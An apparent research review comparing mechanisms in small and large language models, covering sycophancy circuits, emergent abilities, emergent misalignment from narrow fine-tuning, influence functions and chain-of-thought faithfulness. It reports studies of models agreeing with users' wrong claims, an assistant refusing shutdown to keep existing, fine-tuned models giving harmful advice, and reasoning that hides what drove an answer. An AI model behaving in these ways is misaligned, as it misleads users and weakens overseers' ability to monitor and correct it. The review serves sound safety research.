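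Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to compare responses in three preference datasets and measure how strongly human judges favour agreement. In one dataset, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 per cent. In another, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Some of this preference was reasonable, because the users' claims were correct. On false moral or interpersonal claims, judges favoured validation by 23.4 points in one dataset and opposed it by 2.3 in another. Human feedback can reward sycophancy, but how much depends on whose judgements developers collect and on what questions.

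Telling a model about the user can make it agree more, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. So a test that introduces the user at length may give a different result on the same model than one that only states an opinion.

### What happens inside the models

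Several studies have looked inside models for the source of sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters each a user's wrong opinion before each question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's preferred answer began to shift towards the user's around layers 16 to 19 of 32. Without the user's opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct answer around the same layers.

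Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But in Llama the correct answer never built up a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion, so the opinion may stop that lead from forming rather than reverse it later. They also found that swapping internal states between prompts with and without the opinion could suppress or induce sycophancy. In Llama they made the swap at the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the experiment reveals little about where the opinion's influence begins.

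Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found an earlier stage in the same Llama model. Starting around layer 12, information about the user's opinion reached the final position in the prompt, and from layer 17 onwards the model retrieved an answer. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy while hardly affecting accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. These heads were not typical induction heads, and they still carried the opinion when the user described an answer without using any of its words.

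Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user suggested an answer before the question or after the model had replied. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and some of the heads specific to this case appeared to suppress the original answer. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, because Chen and colleagues intervened on the heads. It also suggests that which heads matter depends on whether the user names an answer, rather than on whether the suggestion comes in the prompt or later in the conversation.

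The evidence for three further types of sycophancy is weaker. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8 per cent of the time, while the model's internal states separated all three perfectly. However, the prompts specified which role to play, so the internal states may have differed because the prompts did. The types remained separable when the prompts only described a situation that suggested them, but the wording of those situations also differed. The model mostly used the same attention heads for all three types, and removing the directions specific to each type barely changed the output.

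Unlike these three studies, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the mechanism in small and large models, using 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to a user's correct and incorrect opinions, and separately by how differently they responded to true and false statements. The two rankings shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads, with no clear trend by size. Models of every size therefore seem to register the user's error while responding to it.

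The effect of disabling those heads did change with model size. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, it raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, disabling the heads was no longer enough to raise sycophancy, but removing the direction associated with sycophancy from the model's running total still raised it by 27 points. Pandey interprets this to mean that a few heads perform the function in small models and that large models have more backups for it. That would be relocation, in which more parts carry out the same process.

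Chen and colleagues object that this method probably finds heads that track truth, since it selects them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. Ablating the heads increased sycophancy, which fits the objection because it suggests that they help a model resist the user's influence. Pandey's results are evidence that error detection persists in larger models, but they do not show what transmits the user's influence there. Chen and colleagues traced that influence only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

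The best hint of a new process in larger models comes from their outputs. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct reduced its push by only 0.2 when the prompt described the source as nearly always wrong. The 14- to 72-billion-parameter versions reduced it by 3.6 to 4.3 in the chat format. No base model of any size showed a clear reduction. Larger instruction-tuned models may have acquired a way of judging sources that the small one lacks, or they may use the same process more strongly. It would help decide between the two to find the heads that carry the opinion in each model and check whether the warning about the source changes their output.

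## Does a sudden gain in ability mean that a new mechanism has taken over?

A sudden gain in ability does not necessarily mean that a new mechanism has taken over. Some abilities seem to be missing from small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones, but a skill that improves steadily can produce the same jump if the test gives no credit for partial success. A network can also change its mechanism with little effect on its score.

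### The claim and the reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. GPT-3's score on a test of short sums stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP and 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at about $10^{23}$ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

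If such jumps are real, results from small models do little to predict them. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they suggested.

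Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score the outputs. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

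| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent adds 49. The underlying skill improves smoothly, so the jump in the score gives no reason to suspect a new mechanism. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his colleagues found that larger models got progressively more digits right in addition problems, which makes the improvement look gradual.

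Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the right option first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows smoothly with scale $s$, as in $z_s = a\log s + b$, but the test records only whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size while their scores were still close to chance.

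### What a change of metric leaves unexplained

The ten-token calculation assumes that every token is equally hard and that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster in a few important tokens. It cites a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text were important. How well models predicted those tokens was closely related to how well they performed on tasks, but how well they predicted the other 91 per cent was almost unrelated to task performance. If nine of the ten tokens are easy, the whole answer is right about as often as the one hard token, so requiring all ten to be right doesn't add a jump in the score. The calculation therefore suits a long sum, where any digit can go wrong, better than an answer that depends on one decision.

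Some jumps also appear under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during pretraining. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. All three improved markedly once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show what the models had learned. They might have acquired knowledge, a way of reasoning, or only the ability to answer with a letter.

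A smooth metric can also miss the ability researchers care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. As models grew, the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell steadily and then levelled off, while the share of exactly correct answers jumped. The two measures were only weakly related, and the edit count barely distinguished easy words from hard ones. A smooth curve for edits is therefore poor evidence that the ability to unscramble words grew smoothly.

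The argument is still going on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so their graphs mix the effect of size with random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each size. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

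At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Suppose successful runs score 90, failed runs score 0, and the chance of success is 40 per cent at one size and 60 per cent at the next. The average score rises from 36 to 54. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing a jump from 0 to 90 and a 16 per cent chance of seeing a drop from 90 to 0.

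The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a metric that varies continuously. Each network had either learned to handle longer numbers or had not, even though the probability of learning to do so changed smoothly.

They also found a real threshold, but at a smaller network size than the jump in the most common score. One-layer networks of any width failed on numbers longer than those they had trained on, despite perfect accuracy on the training lengths. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of experiments and at two attention heads per layer in another. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could easily have placed the threshold too high.

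In another experiment, the two clusters correspond to different rules. Networks learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Their training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler one based on word order. On a test that distinguishes the rules, a network that follows the correct rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the simpler rule scores zero. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100, but some scored zero. Networks of the same size, trained on the same data, had learned different rules because their seeds differed.

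The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the final attention layer and output layer, and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around that level or above. The low group had failed to answer in the right format, so the split mostly reflects whether a run used that format. Runs of the same model also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so they probably differed less than models trained from scratch would.

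Luck may also explain some U-shaped trends. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

### Abrupt changes inside a network

The clearest abrupt changes in mechanism happen while a single network trains. In grokking, a small network first memorizes the answers to its training questions but does no better than chance on new ones. After many more passes through the same questions, its accuracy on new ones suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent. The classic examples use modular arithmetic, which the Clock and Pizza networks also learned.

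In grokking, a network's mechanism changes from recalling answers to calculating them. But researchers who looked inside such networks found that the circuit for calculating had been forming gradually while accuracy on new questions stayed flat, as Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Accuracy on new questions is therefore a poor guide to when the change began.

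Hong and Hong also report a sharp transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model that they trained on Shakespeare, although its loss curve showed no sharp change. But some of their measures count correctly spelled words. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady progress in predicting letters could make these measures jump, as with the ten-token answers.

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, are a better example because the loss itself falls abruptly when they form. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains why in a simplified two-layer network. At the start of training, the first layer's attention to the previous token and the second layer's matching are both weak. Slight regularities in the training data strengthen both at a steady rate, with almost no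 effect on the loss. Once both are strong enough, attention quickly concentrates on the matching positions and the loss drops sharply.

They tested this account by removing the regularity that directly strengthens attention to the previous token. As their theory predicted, that attention then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Smooth changes in the weights can therefore produce an abrupt change of mechanism that is not an artifact of the metric.

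### Why training time is not the same as size

A network's weights after 10,000 training steps develop from its weights after 9,000, so a transition between those steps is a change within one network. A larger model starts from its own random weights rather than from those of a smaller model, and Zhao and colleagues point out that giving both models the same seed creates no meaningful connection between them. A difference between two model sizes therefore doesn't show that any one network changed.

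Induction heads show how different change during training can be from change with model size. They form abruptly during training, but Olsson and colleagues found them in models of every size with more than one layer, and they formed at a similar point in training. A graph comparing finished models by size would therefore show no jump in the presence of induction heads beyond two layers.

A sudden gain during training can still appear as a sudden gain with model size. If larger models reach a transition sooner and every model trains for the same number of steps, models above a certain size will have passed it and smaller ones will not. The smaller models might only need more training. In other cases, more training can't help. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers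 to solve at a given difficulty. That threshold does depend on size, and changing the metric would not remove it, but the task is artificial.

### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a network switches from one strategy to another. In one of its three settings, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, each with its own mix of ball types. To predict the next ball, the network can memorise the urns, work out which one the balls probably came from, and use that urn's mix. Or it can estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far, which also works for an urn it has never encountered. The other two settings replace the urns with linear equations and labelled items.

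Memorising predicts the training data better, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with memorising. The last term is the extra complexity of memorising, with each strategy's complexity raised to the power $\beta$ before the subtraction. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, and fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's behaviour.

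Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss from memorising adds up until it outweighs the complexity term, and the network switches to memorising. More urns make memorising more complex, which delays the switch.

The switch can happen quickly. In an invented example where the complexity term is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.1, $\eta$ is −2 after 6,400 steps and memorising gets 12 per cent of the weight. It gets 50 per cent after 10,000 steps and 88 per cent after 14,400. The formula is continuous, yet the network's behaviour changes from mostly generalising to mostly memorising.

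Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the amount of training, and repeated the analysis with different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions. With only three fitted numbers for each set of training runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well. On average, it explained 97 per cent of the variance for linear equations, had a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and had an agreement score of 0.92 for labelled items. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

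Wider networks memorised more. The fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased, so the formula penalised memorising less for its complexity. Size could therefore change the strategy a network mainly uses without adding a new one. But Wurgaft and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from the behaviour of networks at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width and did not predict it. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour.

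### Two mechanisms, one prediction

Wurgaft and colleagues inferred their two strategies from outputs alone, so they did not identify the mechanisms behind them. Gibson and colleagues looked inside two-layer transformers trained on a similar problem. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Gibson's team ablated connections one at a time to find out which ones the network used.

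The network used an induction head to generalise and a different circuit to memorise. The memorising circuit averaged information about neighbouring pairs of states into a "task vector" that identified the chain. A later block of neurons combined this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted according to the second chain.

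Which circuit the network ended up using depended partly on which formed first. The network memorised the chains before an induction head could form when there were fewer than about 94, but the induction head formed first when there were more. Near this boundary, some of the 64 runs with different seeds formed an induction head quickly and others never did. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that the timing of the two circuits determines the outcome, at least in this small network.

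A second boundary in the number of chains depends on the network's capacity. A network that has learned to generalise eventually switches to memorising if the number of chains is below this boundary, but continues to generalise if there are too many to store. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated a value of about 7,000 chains, because the switch takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches the boundary. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the block that reads the task vector lowered the boundary tenfold. A larger network might therefore end up memorising data from which a smaller one has to generalise.

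Some changes of mechanism were gradual. Memorising networks at first identified chains by how often each state occurred, and later came to use pairs of states as well. The memorising circuit could also learn to generalise, given enough chains and a large enough task vector. It then made nearly the same predictions as an induction head, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which circuit was at work. A formula like that of Wurgaft and colleagues would classify both circuits as the generalising strategy.

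### A claimed reorganisation between 8 and 70 billion parameters

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) claims that increasing model size reorganises how language models reason about law but not about mathematics. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, mainly by the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in each model's internal states across many problems.

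| Type of problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Code | 115 | 92 |

Anderson calls the change on the legal task a phase transition, but acknowledges that two model sizes can't show whether it was sudden or gradual. The models also come from different Llama releases, so their training may differ as well as their size. The legal task was to classify Supreme Court opinions and the mathematical task was to solve word problems, so the difference in results between the two subjects could come from the length or format of the questions.

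Even a real change in these numbers would be weak evidence about mechanism. Anderson measured the internal states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the measurements may mainly reflect how the model represents the question. The study includes no ablations or other interventions, and we cannot infer what a model computes from the number of dimensions it uses.

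I also suspect that the measure reached a ceiling. It is 501 for law in the small model and for mathematics in both models, even though the models' internal states differ in length and the datasets have little in common. If the analysis kept only the first 500 dimensions, 501 would mean "more than 500". The representation of mathematics could then have changed considerably between the two models without affecting the reported number.

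## Can small and large models show the same worrying behaviour for different reasons?

An explanation of harmful behaviour in a small model applies to a larger one only if the behaviour has the same cause in both. The evidence so far shows that the cause can depend on the training data. It is much less clear whether it also depends on model size, because few studies have compared the internals of small and large models trained in the same way.

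### The texts behind a refusal to be shut down

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) investigated which training texts did most to make a particular passage likely. In the passage, someone asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to go on existing and learning.

The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model many times, leaving out a different text each time, which would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. For a training text $z$ and an output $q$, the score is

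$$\text{influence}(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

$L$ is the loss, and $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes when each weight changes slightly. $H$ measures how sharply the overall training loss curves, which affects how far one extra text would move the weights. The score is high when training on $z$ would also make $q$ more likely.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the passage but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared the passage's theme but few of its words. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. In another, a man is dying of thirst in a desert.

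This suggests that the larger model had learned something about wanting to survive, while the smaller one had mostly learned phrases. But the refusal to be shut down came from a fine-tuned assistant, and Grosse and colleagues used the two pretrained models only to score that fixed passage. Neither model would necessarily have produced it. They could search only part of the training data, and they counted only the weights in the neuron blocks, not those in the attention heads. They also expect their approximation to miss some important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

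Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well such methods work by retraining small GPT-2-type models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They then took test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

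With the best method, up to 86 per cent of the top ten texts had the right property for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent did for reflexives. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. Many of the other texts were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, though, 66 per cent of the top texts for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method also needed an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one, and the shutdown passage had no incorrect version.

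A highly ranked text is probably relevant, but it may share only a minor feature with the output. The change from phrases to themes is plausible, and Sindlinger and colleagues found a slight version of it, with models trained on more text drawing on a wider range of related sentences for reflexives. But one passage and a few dozen texts are weak evidence for a claim about why large models resist shutdown.

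### A threshold at 200 billion parameters?

Emergent misalignment allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can try to produce it in models of any size. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

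Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. For seven of the open models, the table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored in each of two training runs.

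| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Neither |

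Only two open models showed the effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models below some capacity do not reliably develop emergent misalignment.

The threshold is uncertain. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B (1.53 points against 1.12), but it did not qualify because its first run had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff. A slightly lower p-value in that run would have put the threshold at 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671 billion parameters, did not show the effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few of the largest models could be driving the correlation, or that it could reflect differences between model families. GPT-4o's place on the graph also depends on an outside estimate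 of its size.

They then looked at checkpoints during fine-tuning. At the last checkpoint where misalignment was not statistically significant, models had on average acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. A smaller effect could have been present earlier without reaching significance. Still, broad misalignment clearly lagged behind the narrow task in most cases.

The smaller models that stayed aligned might simply have needed more training steps, which would also explain the threshold. Every model trained for about 40 steps, and the larger ones tended to become misaligned sooner. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1, step 12 or 24 for Qwen3-235B, step 28 for Llama-3.1-70B and step 32 for Qwen3-30B-Base. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is an exception, because its last such checkpoint was step 36 despite its size. Schreiber and Goldstein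 did not test this explanation by training the models for longer.

### The same effect in much smaller models

Other training data produce emergent misalignment in models far smaller than 200 billion parameters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) induced it in a model with only 0.5 billion, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. The effect was again stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. However, many of their test sentences concern harm and safety, which bad medical advice teaches about directly, so part of the effect may be what the models learned from that advice rather than broader misalignment.

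Among smaller models, the trend with size disappears or reverses. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which found that among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to be less misaligned. The correlation between size and lower misalignment was fairly strong (0.63), but with so few models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

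Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. If $r$ is how often a model misbehaves, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. They found no clear relationship with size. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model had the highest average score (0.57), followed by Llama-3.3-70B (0.31). Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. These figures come from one training run per model and dataset, and Ministral also became less capable, which may have raised its score.

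Models with the same overall misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. A small testbed could therefore match a large model's misalignment rate without showing the same behaviour.

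The form of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as functions in a computer program, and insecure code as replies to someone asking for advice. The content stayed the same, but the code versions were on average 52.5 per cent less effective. Comparing a small model trained on bad advice with a large one trained on insecure code therefore mixes the effect of size with that of the data.

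A model that seems resistant to emergent misalignment may only have learned less from its training examples, so it also helps to know how well each model learned them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject, then tested them on others. The more often a model gave unsafe medical advice, for instance, the more often it gave unsafe advice about home repairs. On a scale stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, the rates fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted all five models.

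That shared line doesn't mean that the models share a mechanism. One of the five, Falcon Mamba, has no attention heads, so the five cannot share a circuit of attention heads. The line's slope also depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. When they trained only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects, but sycophancy still spread just as easily.

### Looking for the cause inside

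Finding that a behaviour changes above a certain model size would not show whether its cause also changes, because large models might only rely more heavily on a feature that small ones also have. Researchers would have to compare the internals of small and large models to find out.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It covers four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break down a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and requests to ignore safety rules, and weakened features related to refusing requests and being an assistant.

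Vetter and colleagues then strengthened individual features in models fine-tuned on good advice. About a fifth of the features they tried caused misalignment. One of them made the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they tested this. Vetter and colleagues compare the Gemma feature with the "toxic persona" that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified in GPT-4o. A similar kind of feature therefore seems able to cause the behaviour in models of very different sizes.

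There are reasons for caution, however. Vetter and colleagues chose which features to test by looking for themes such as jailbreaking and manipulation in the features' descriptions, so some of the similarity between models comes from the selection. The four models also come from different families or generations. The features that worked had varied effects, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation.

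*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether something similar is necessary. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have worked by keeping the model from learning the harmful lesson.

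Li and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. In models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, they measured how close each test question lay to the training data in the original model's internal space. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were. This contrast counts against a wholesale change of character, but it is still compatible with a persona feature that fine-tuning strengthens mainly in contexts resembling the training data.

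They also provide the clearest evidence that the same broad misbehaviour can have different internal causes. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour after different kinds of fine-tuning. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. These comparisons varied only the training data, not the model's size.

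The internal changes look more consistent within one type of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on different kinds of harmful advice and found three attention heads that mattered in every version. The heads' outputs in one version could partly replace those in another.

Transferring results between models is harder. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tried to reduce misalignment by steering models away from a harmful direction. Within a single model, this generally worked better than steering along control directions. A direction taken from a different model family still reduced misalignment, but in all six combinations at least one control did at least half as well. The families may have different mechanisms, or the direction may have been translated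 badly, since two models' internal states do not have matching coordinates.

Some apparent signs of a mechanism may be unreliable even in the model where researchers found them. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to an abrupt change in the fine-tuned weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful and harmless advice in turn, and found that the abrupt change and the start of misalignment did not consistently occur together.

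None of these studies trains several sizes of one model family on the same data, matches them for how well they learned the narrow task, and then disables the suspected cause in each. That experiment would show whether small models become misaligned for the same reason as large ones. So far, there is better evidence that the cause varies with the training data than that it varies with model size.

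### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Reading it is useful only if the reasoning affects the answer. A small model might need its written steps to reach an answer that a larger one could reach without them, so the same text would play a different role in each.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect varied widely between tasks. To compare model sizes, they checked how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the reasoning.

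Ability probably explains much of that trend. If a model already answers 95 per cent of questions correctly without reasoning, writing out the steps can correct few of its answers. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that models depended less on their reasoning when doing easier sums. A large model might therefore depend on its reasoning as much as a small one does if each were given problems that it found hard.

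Those models predate the ones that developers now train specifically to reason at length. Much of the research on these newer models is about a slightly different question, which is whether the written reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When a model used a hint without mentioning it, the written steps may still have affected the answer, but they left out something else that influenced it.

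Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time, so at least one of the arguments must have been a rationalisation. This happened in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The stronger model did better, although neither company has published its model's size. As with sycophancy, the trend depends on which failure the test measures.

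*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compares three models from the Qwen3 family, which can answer with or without reasoning. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.5 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 30.2 | 25.7 |

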